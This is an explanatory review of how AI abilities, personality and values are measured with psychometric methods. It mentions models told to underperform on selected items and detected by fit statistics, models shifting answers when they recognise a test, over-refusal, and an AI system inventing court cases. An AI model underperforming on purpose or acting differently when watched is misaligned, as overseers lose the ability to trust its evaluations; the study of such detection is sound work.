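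The count is informative, especially because the olympiad uses new problems every year, so the systems could not have memorised the answers. Converting it to an IQ only adds implications that the result cannot support. Few people train for mathematics competitions, so the rarity of a perfect score partly reflects interest and opportunity. An IQ of 177 would also lead a reader to expect an exceptional vocabulary and quick learning in a new job, but neither follows from solving olympiad problems.

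Human tests leave out important abilities that test-makers can take for granted in people, as Davis notes in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter written for the OECD. Even a fair comparison between people and AI systems will miss those abilities. For example, a language model has passed the American bar exam, yet Sühr and colleagues cite a case in which a judge sanctioned three lawyers for relying on court cases that an AI system had made up. Bar examiners have had little reason to test whether candidates invent cases, because law graduates rarely do.

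Sühr and colleagues do not object to using benchmarks to rank models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed the same. A ranking can therefore be trustworthy even if nobody knows what trait, if any, it reflects. But Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. This is a serious limitation because rival companies train their language models on different data. The difference also applies to people, who do not learn from the data used to train models, so a model that outperforms them on one task may do worse than them on a similar one.

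### Raven's matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices show how much a human test depends on conditions that machines do not meet. Each puzzle is a pattern or a grid of shapes with a piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the piece from six or eight options. John Raven, who had studied with Spearman, designed the test in the 1930s to measure *g* with a single type of puzzle. The puzzles get steadily harder, so someone who fails one is less likely to solve those after it, and the score roughly marks how hard a puzzle the person can solve. Scores correlate highly with those on other intelligence tests.

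Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, conclude that testing AI systems with Raven's-style puzzles has so far been invalid. In people, "intelligence" refers to whatever makes scores on different tasks go together, but a machine may solve the puzzles by some other means. Collections of computer-generated puzzles for AI systems also seldom meet the requirements of human tests, which are short and varied, with difficulty spread evenly over the range of ability. People see the puzzles for the first time in the exam, whereas developers had trained most of the systems in the review on very similar ones.

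When these conditions fail, the score has little value. Raven's puzzles are deliberately remote from everyday life so that experience will not help, and solving them is therefore of almost no use in itself. A machine's score on them matters only if it predicts something else about the machine. A programming test is more useful in this respect, because a machine that passes it can at least write the programs in the test.

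To preserve the comparison with human testing, Yang and Kunda suggest treating a whole learning task as the equivalent, for an AI system, of a single puzzle. A tester could train systems on some shapes and rules, test them on others, and make the task harder by increasing the difference between the training and test material. This would measure how well systems learn, which is close to the original purpose of intelligence tests. The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his to find out which children would struggle to learn at school.

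### Contamination and coaching

Contamination resembles coaching for an exam. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises scores by 115 points on the SAT, a US college entrance test scored from 400 to 1,600. Language models can learn from far more practice material than anyone could memorise in 20 hours. A contaminated model may also have been trained on the exam's actual questions and answers, so unlike a coached student, it may not have to solve them.

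CryptoSlate reports that, in one set of results from Tracking AI, GPT-4o scored 95 on the public Mensa Norway test and 64 on a test that the site keeps offline. Contamination could explain the 31-point gap, but so could harder puzzles in the offline test. Giving both tests to the same group of people would show whether the offline one is harder.

Researchers can look for leaked questions directly. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that searches the web for each question in a benchmark and uses GPT-5 to check whether the results reveal it. A match shows that models could have learned the question, though not that any particular model did.

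Item-fit statistics offer another approach, based on the answers alone. For each system, the tester compares the result x (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with p, the probability of a right answer under the Rasch model:

surprise = (x − p)² / (p × (1 − p))

The outfit mean square is the average surprise over all the systems, and it should be about 1. The infit mean square is a similar average that gives less weight to systems for which the item is far too easy or too hard. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applies these statistics to answers from AI systems, using cut-offs of 1.30 and 1.1. Other researchers recommend the 1.1 cut-off for samples above 1,000.

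Suppose that 25 strong models each have a 50% chance of answering a hard item correctly, and 25 weak models each have a 5% chance. About one weak model would be expected to answer it correctly. If five do because the question was in their training data, each of those five answers has a surprise of 19. The outfit rises to 2.4 and the infit to about 1.5, so the item fails both checks.

A high value does not prove contamination, since a badly worded question or a wrong answer key can have the same effect. Contamination can also leave the values normal, because an item that every model has memorised looks easy, and a model that has memorised the whole benchmark looks very able. These statistics therefore work best when some models have memorised some of the items.

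Person-fit statistics apply the same idea to one system's answers across many items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used them on models told to underperform on selected questions and detected at least 80% of the cases. A model that has memorised some answers should also produce an odd pattern, with unexpected successes instead of failures, but the experiment did not test this.

### Sequestered tests

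The most direct way to protect against contamination is to keep the questions secret, as publishers do with IQ tests. NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July for this purpose. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their margins of error. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds eventually.

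According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the three tests involve controlling quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons), checking images of genetic variants, and spotting emergencies in imagery. Each test has between 641 and 10,000 trials. With 10,000 trials, a tester can measure an error rate to within about one percentage point.

That precision applies only to the task in question. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, at least while the programme has so few of them. Keeping the test data secret also doesn't prevent a system from learning from public material that closely resembles it, and it makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find. Developers who can submit repeated versions may gradually tune their models to the hidden test by watching which changes raise the score.

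Keeping a test secret also does not help with measurement invariance. If Raven had kept his puzzles secret, no model could have memorised them, but a high score would still not be evidence that a model was good at anything else.

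## Can general abilities of AI systems be measured on scales of their own?

If a test made for people isn't meaningful for machines, researchers can try to build one that wasn't designed around people. Universal psychometrics is the programme of measuring the abilities of humans, animals and machines by one set of principles. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) argue that such a test must give every test-taker the same task and change only the interface, the way the test-taker receives information and responds. Examiners already do this when they test a blind person aloud and a deaf person in writing. An interface is fair if it neither adds information about the task nor hides any.

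A scale made for AI systems can't base a task's difficulty on what people find hard, so researchers use a measure from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Legg and Hutter used this idea to define intelligence as the reward an agent would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can run this as a test, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity.

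### The 2011 prototype

In the master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) tried a practical version on 20 people and a simple learning program. The people, aged 20 to 50, were doctoral students, researchers and lecturers from a university department.

The test had seven worlds, each with three to nine cells joined by paths. The test-taker moved from cell to cell while two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern. Test-takers earned a reward for sharing a cell with Good and a penalty for sharing one with Evil. They had to discover this and then predict where Good would go next. People saw coloured cells and symbols on a screen, while the program received the characters' positions as strings of zeros and ones. Each test allowed 350 moves in total.

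The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and corrects it after every move. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play would average zero, the program averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published statistics imply that any true advantage the people had was at most about 0.05.

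The comparison favoured the program, because Insa Cabrera had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, whereas most of the people said they had understood the rules only about halfway through. Insa Cabrera concluded that a test can work for people and for machines separately and still fail to put them on the same scale, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. The likely fault was the choice of worlds, which favoured simple patterns and so left almost no room for social behaviour or for applying what was learned in one exercise to the next. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agree that the prototype may well be universal but does not measure intelligence properly.

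They could tell because they took for granted that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. A mathematical definition can guarantee that everybody faces the same task, but showing that the score measures intelligence requires evidence from outside the test. In 2011 that evidence was common sense, which is much less help in deciding how a current language model should rank against a person.

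### Do benchmark scores reflect one ability?

Another approach starts from AI systems' existing scores. Psychologists inferred *g* from correlations between people's test scores, and researchers have looked for a similar general factor in language models' scores.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with the 3,862 models on the public OpenLLM Leaderboard and removed redundant ones until 591 were left. They expected the tests to divide into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, but no such division fitted the data. The data instead fitted a model with one general factor behind every test, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81, so this factor alone would make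 two typical tests correlate at 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66, compared with the actual average correlation of 0.73.

Later analyses give even higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models on five benchmarks. These percentages are hard to compare because each depends on which models and tests were analyzed. The same paper reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, although that figure may rest on very few models.

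### General ability or sheer size?

Kearns suspects that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers increase parameters, training data and computing power together, a pattern known as a scaling law. Larger models therefore tend to score higher on most benchmarks, which could make two benchmarks correlate even if nothing else connected them.

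Suppose that scores on a chemistry test and a translation test each correlate at 0.8 with size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.64 between the tests. If the actual correlation is 0.70, the correlation among models of the same size is

(0.70 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.17

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks. Ordinary factor analysis, which ignores model size, produced a dominant general factor. That factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted results on unseen tasks more accurately than an earlier method that ignored measurement error.

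Size is probably not the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count accounted for only 25% of the differences between models on the general factor. But parameter count leaves out training data and computing power, which may account for part of the other 75%.

Size and general ability may also not be competing explanations. If enlarging a model improves its reasoning, and reasoning helps with every task, then size is a cause of general ability. Adjusting for size statistically would then remove part of the ability that researchers are looking for. The correlations can't show whether this is the case, but an experiment might. Developers can train copies of the same size on different material and see whether the copy that gets better at mathematics also gets better at translation.

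### Models have relatives

Factor analysis normally treats each test-taker as an independent draw from a stable population, but many of the models on a leaderboard are adapted versions of the same few originals and share their strengths and weaknesses. The 4,576 models on the second version of the OpenLLM Leaderboard used only 64 distinct architectures. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than a human population.

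Treating models from the same family as unrelated makes results look more certain than they are. If 100 models come from ten families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8, an average over all of them is only about as precise as an average over 12 unrelated models (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8)). A standard analysis will calculate its margins of error as if all 100 were unrelated.

The mix of models tested can even create a general factor. For example, two benchmarks might be uncorrelated among current models, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. Adding an equal number of older models, with the same spread but average scores 30 points lower on both, would produce a correlation of 0.90 in the combined group, even if the benchmarks were also uncorrelated among the older models. The correlation would come from the gap between generations, which would account for 225 of the 250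 squared points of variance on each benchmark.

This may be why studies disagree about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling). A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites this change as an example of how unstable factors are when the sample of models keeps changing. The two earlier studies also used different tests and methods, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

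### Are reasoning and knowledge separate abilities?

Benchmark makers label their tests "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias". If the labels are right, tests with the same label should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests with different labels should rank them less similarly, which they call discriminant validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of abilities and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or because answers in the wrong format had distorted the rankings. Among the ability benchmarks, labels made little difference to how well two benchmarks agreed. A reasoning benchmark, for example, typically agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. Summarisation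 was the only exception.

They then checked individual answers using AUC, the probability that a prediction method rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming a separate ability for each benchmark, instead of one shared ability, raised the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs with one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. By this test, knowledge and reasoning benchmarks are no more distinct than two reasoning benchmarks are.

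Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those that shared a label, such as "bias", "refusal" or "safety detection", often barely agreed with each other, and some pairs tended to rank models in opposite orders. The distinction between refusal and over-refusal did hold up. Models gain points on refusal benchmarks for turning down harmful requests and lose points on over-refusal benchmarks for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and treating the two as separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062.

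How a benchmark was scored often mattered more than its label. When Desai and colleagues analysed both together, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When they classified scoring only by whether a benchmark used an AI judge, a shared label no longer helped predict agreement.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a label can mislead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve a model's "bias" score by improving its reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only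 bias result that companies report when they release a model.

This doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability in a model. People's vocabulary and block-pattern scores also correlate, and psychologists separate the two abilities only after allowing for *g*. Desai and colleagues did not allow for a general factor, but suggest doing so in future work. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) did include one, and found that scores on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems still correlated more than that factor could explain, probably because MMLU contains science and mathematics questions. Models may well have more specific abilities, but total scores on ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to find them.

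Safety benchmarks may also disagree for several reasons. One is measurement error, which weakens correlations even between tests of the same thing. Desai and colleagues also point out that a word like "bias" may cover several properties that need not be correlated. In either case, a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence about how a model will do on another.

### The case for a theory of abilities

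In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) accept that the sensible way to assess a system with one job, such as driving, is to test it on that job rather than measure its abilities. But people use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody foresaw, and no set of tests can cover them all. If a small number of constructs underlies performance, measuring those constructs would let testers predict results on new tasks and explain failures on old ones.

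They propose identifying the constructs from expert theory or from patterns in the data, writing items that depend almost entirely on one construct, and then checking that the scores are reliable and predict something. The constructs don't have to be the ones used to test people. Processing speed is a sign of intelligence in people, but small models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Confabulation, which means producing false information without meaning to deceive, is rare among healthy people and common among AI systems, so it may be worth measuring on its own scale.

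Wang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that one could confidently predict that a system will be a good medical assistant from its excellent communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, without testing it on specific tasks. That would be reasonable only if researchers had already shown that these constructs predict how well AI systems do medical work. They would have to show this on tasks that weren't used to build the theory.

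### ADeLe

Zhou and colleagues put this idea to the test with ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which the journal *Nature* published in April 2026. Instead of inferring abilities from the correlations between models, they rated what each task requires. The 2025 preprint describes the procedure:

1. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand from 0 to "5 or above", with three example items per level. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern how unusual and how long the task is. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.
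2. They gathered 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4o rated every item on every rubric.
3. They ran 15 models on the items.
4. For each model and each demand, they plotted the success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.
5. For each model, they trained a separate program to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get it right.

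Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 items, 62% of which it answered correctly. If the tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The calculation also uses only that model's own answers, so it avoids the problem of related models.

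A model's 18 abilities form a profile. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, were clearly better at logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at working out what people think, but only about 300 items tested this.

The ratings also help explain why benchmark labels are unreliable. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on almost every other ability, so a model could fail it for many reasons. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time had items of similar difficulty, so they could not separate good models from very good ones.

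### How far can the ratings be trusted?

Five people rated a sample of the items. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the rubrics. They then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86. The preprint calls this second figure a rank correlation in one place and an agreement index in another. If GPT-4o rated every item one level too high, every model's measured abilities would also be one level too high, but a rank correlation, like a retest correlation, would not change.

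The link between the levels and human performance is looser. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues match level L to a group of 10^L people that should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets the item right. By that standard, about one person in four can solve a level 1 item and about three in 10,000 can solve a level 4 item. Yet the preprint illustrates a possible level 4 demand with the Sally–Anne task, in which one character moves another's marble while its owner is away, and the test-taker has to say where the owner will look for it. Most children can do this by the time they start school. The levels are therefore not reliable estimates of how many people could do a task.

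### How accurate were the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues compared their prediction program with two others that used the text of the question. One relied on standard numerical representations of the words, and the other was a Llama model they trained for the purpose. The table gives the average AUC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What was new to the program | Demand ratings | Word representations | Trained Llama model |
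|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On new items from familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than the trained Llama model's, though training on the ratings took four seconds, compared with 300 hours for Llama. The ratings-based predictions were better on unfamiliar material, where a theory of abilities is supposed to help. On new benchmarks, their estimated chances of success were also more accurate, off by about four percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two methods.

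But the advantage was much smaller for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the ratings beat the trained Llama model by 0.006 to 0.044 for the six reasoning models, compared with 0.045 to 0.106 for the nine other models. For OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, the ratings scored 0.710 and the Llama model 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, since o1 got 84% of the battery right. If they are right, harder items would restore the advantage, but the study could not show this.

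Accurate predictions also don't prove that a model has 18 separate abilities. The program used the item ratings and not the ability profiles, so its success is better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles. It predicted almost as well with six of the ratings as with all 19.

The ability scores also depend more on the choice of items than the Llama example suggests. To measure natural science at level 5, the method uses items that need level 5 science and no more than level 5 of any other ability. Some of those items will also need level 5 reasoning, and a model that fails them because it reasons badly will get a lower score for science. According to the supplement, the curves depend on how the demands are combined in the battery's items. Items that make only one demand would solve this, but they are rare in existing benchmarks.

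Estimates of ability above level 5 are partly guesswork. Few items are that hard, so Zhou and colleagues anchored each curve by assuming that every model would fail completely at level 20, and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit. For stronger models, they propose harder items and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would leave the existing ratings below level 5 unchanged. The rubrics also cover only text tasks, which leaves out robots and systems that work with images.

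## Are personality and values in AI systems measured reliably?

Unlike tests of ability, questionnaires about personality and values have no right answers, so the score depends on how a model describes itself. Researchers use them because they are cheap, and because scores for caution or honesty might help predict bad behaviour before a model is released to the public. The scores are useful for this only if the model's answers are repeatable and match what it does.

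### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Most personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The tester sends the model one statement at a time, often in a fresh conversation, and asks for a number, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, such as "I keep my cool" on a neuroticism scale. The scoring program subtracts the answers to these statements from 6, then averages all the answers.

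Values questionnaires work in much the same way. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), the model reads a short description of a person and picks one of six phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The researchers present the options in both orders, in case an option's position affects the model's choice.

### Do the answers repeat?

Early studies disagreed about how consistently language models answer questionnaires. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) tried 2,500 combinations of settings per model and found that answers to a Big Five questionnaire were satisfactorily consistent. Other researchers reported in 2023 and 2024 that models often answered inconsistently when the options were reordered or a statement was negated.

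In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Rewording the statements changed most models' answers about as often as it changed the answers of 144 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers more often. On the sexism test, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% of its answers after the reversal, but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19%, about what choosing randomly among the six options would give.

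Newer models usually give consistent answers when the same test is repeated unchanged. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models play the same 30 survey respondents 20 times. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and 23 models matched or exceeded the 0.78 for real people.

That comparison favors the models, because a rerun doesn't include the changes in mood and opinion that affect people who retake a survey. For this reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) avoids the term "test-retest reliability" for reruns.

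*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between values, with some scenarios repeated after three to four weeks. Repeating identical scenarios, even after a long gap, would not reveal every problem, because a model may make the same choice each time but a different one when the story around the choice changes.

### Why single answers wobble and averages hold

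In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. Three statements appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of the 139 usable pairs, and their correlation was 0.55. Another 35 statements appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale, giving two sets of answers per model. When each set was averaged, the two averages correlated at 0.915.

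Averaging explains the difference. Suppose answers to each statement have a variance of 1 across models, and answers on a repeat correlate with the first answers at 0.55. Then 0.55 of the variance is repeatable and 0.45 is luck. Luck on one statement is independent of luck on another, so averaging over 35 statements cuts the variance from luck to 0.45 / 35, or 0.013.

The repeatable part shrinks less if models that give high answers to one statement tend to give high answers to others. An average correlation of just 0.13 between different statements would leave a repeatable variance of about 0.14. The reliability of the average would then be 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.013), or about 0.92, close to the observed figure. (The 0.55 comes from only three statements, so this is a rough check.)

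If the answers to the 35 statements had nothing in common, averaging them would shrink the repeatable part as fast as the random part, and the average would be no more reliable than a single answer. The high correlation therefore shows that the answers have something in common, but it could be a personality trait or just a habit of choosing high numbers.

Averaging repeated answers to the same question also makes the measurements more reliable. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that models' ratings of the same item on a scale from −10 to 10 typically varied by about 2.4 points, partly because of the other items in the same batch. Yet the average ratings had a median reliability of 1.00 for morality and 0.96 for economic value. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's values, even when the model's average rating is very stable.

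### Answering habits

Models' answers to different questionnaires have a lot in common. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in models' scores on the 45 questionnaires. Scores on an empathy questionnaire and a mindfulness questionnaire each correlated with this component at more than 0.9. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with statements that would make a person look good. Their empathy scores may therefore partly reflect how readily they claim to have feelings.

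A simpler habit is to favour one end of the answer scale whatever the statement says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this habit from the trait by comparing ordinary and reversed statements. If F is a model's average answer to the ordinary statements and R its average answer to the reversed ones, both measured from the midpoint of the scale and before any reversal, then

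F = trait + habit

R = −trait + habit

Half the difference between F and R gives the trait, and half their sum gives the habit.

Because some items are reverse-scored, a model that answers 4 to everything on the neuroticism scale gets an ordinary-looking 3.1, and a model that answers 2 to everything gets 2.9. The equations give both models a trait score of zero and attribute their answers to habit, with the first model answering one point high and the second one point low.

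F and R will correlate negatively if test-takers differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in habit. Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five traits were between −0.69 and −0.82, but among 56 models they were between +0.61 and +0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculated that habit accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Five of the models had given the same number to every statement, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

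Answering habits can also make a questionnaire look reliable. On questionnaires and tasks where almost every item was scored in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96. When the items were balanced across both directions, the average correlation between them fell to about zero and alpha turned negative.

The ten proprietary models showed the habit about half as strongly as the 46 open ones, which had at most 70 billion parameters, but still much more strongly than an average person. The 81–90% is also a share of the differences between models, so if training gives most models similar personalities, even a modest habit will account for most of the remaining differences.

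### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for humans ask about things like parties and haircuts, so poor results might mean only that the questions don't suit AI systems. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested warnings (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*).

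The items covered 12 tendencies from research on AI safety and evaluation. Each tendency had 20 statements, about half of them reversed, and five scenarios with a choice of four responses. The statements described behaviour rather than feelings and avoided "always" and "never", which tend to get the same answer from every model. One statement about wordiness was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

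Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras used the first 15 rounds to find groups of statements on which models' answers rose and fell together. A statement stayed in if its loading was at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on all the others. This left 100 statements in five scales:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
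- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** originality, confidence and strong opinions.
- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers.

To compare these self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 everyday requests, five times each. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 responses on the same five properties, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

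| Scale | Alpha | Correlation between rounds 1–15 and 16–30 | Self-description and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.974 | 0.965 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | 0.975 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The run-to-run correlations are high partly because each score averages 15 rounds. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that a single round would have a reliability of about 0.92 for verbosity but only 0.65 for deference. All the models rejected a deferential description of themselves, so their deference scores were close together and small random differences could change their order. An answering habit, such as agreeing with most statements, could also have raised the alphas for boldness and verbosity, because few reversed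 statements remained on those scales.

The models' self-descriptions barely matched how people rated their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible despite the noise. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Verbosity matched best, but with only 25 models, the interval for its correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and models that called themselves wordy did not reliably write longer answers.

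Models' rankings on the statements were essentially unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios about the same tendencies, even though both were self-descriptions.

Checking such a questionnaire only against AI judges could hide the problem. Self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, so a developer who used only AI judges would have concluded that the scale worked. The evidence for this difference is weak, because it comes from one of several comparisons and is barely statistically significant.

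### Do models behave as they say they do?

Jung and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They had models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, much as they do in people. But models with low sexism scores tended to show more sexism in their letters, and those with low racism scores tended to show more racism in their housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires' blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that an ordinary request does not.

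The sexism result is less secure than the racism result. The researchers counted a model as more sexist if its letters about women used more "communal" words, and their list of these words includes "him" and "her". "Her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", so letters about women will contain more of the listed words for purely grammatical reasons.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. Models often described themselves as thinking before acting, then recommended impulsive actions. When the researchers asked the same question 20 times and told the model to commit to one option, it recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average, even where people were evenly split. So models can have stable dispositions that their self-descriptions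 don't reveal.

Self-description predicts behaviour better when the questions are specific. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. The correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour averaged 0.40 over three tasks. It was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy (giving way to others who are wrong) and 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same tasks.

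On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. Models gave more stereotyped answers in runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern, but including this task still lowers the average correlation to 0.25. All these correlations compare runs of one model under different settings, so they don't show that a buyer could use a questionnaire to identify the most honest of several models.

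Sharing a conversation also strengthened the relationship between the model's questionnaire answers and its behavior on the task, because its stated intentions were still in the prompt when it did the task. In separate conversations, the relationship remained for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. A developer who wants to predict how a model will treat future users needs the result from separate conversations.

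People's self-descriptions are not very accurate either. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review by Dang, King and Inzlicht in which questionnaires and behavioural measures of the same trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. Compared with that range, Contreras's average of 0.09 is unremarkable, as is the failure of Big Five scores to predict behaviour in a single card game. Specific intentions correlate more strongly with behaviour, at about 0.47 according to Kocielnik and colleagues.

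But the comparison favours the models. Contreras compared self-descriptions with dozens of human ratings of each model, which should reveal a relationship more easily than one laboratory task would. The sexism questionnaire also has some link to behaviour in people, whereas in models the relationship was reversed. Jung and colleagues cite research in which people with higher scores judged female job applicants more harshly.

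### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Contreras describes a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers became more socially desirable as they received more questionnaire items, shifting by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models.

A highly repeatable questionnaire score may describe only how the model behaves in tests, and rerunning the questionnaire will not reveal whether it does. Asking each question in a fresh conversation keeps the model from seeing the other items, but a single statement with a five-point scale still looks like part of a questionnaire. Behavioural tests can have the same problem if their scenarios are obviously artificial.

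Testers can present the same situation both as an obvious test and as an ordinary request to see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, its behaviour on the ordinary request is the better guide to how it will behave with users.

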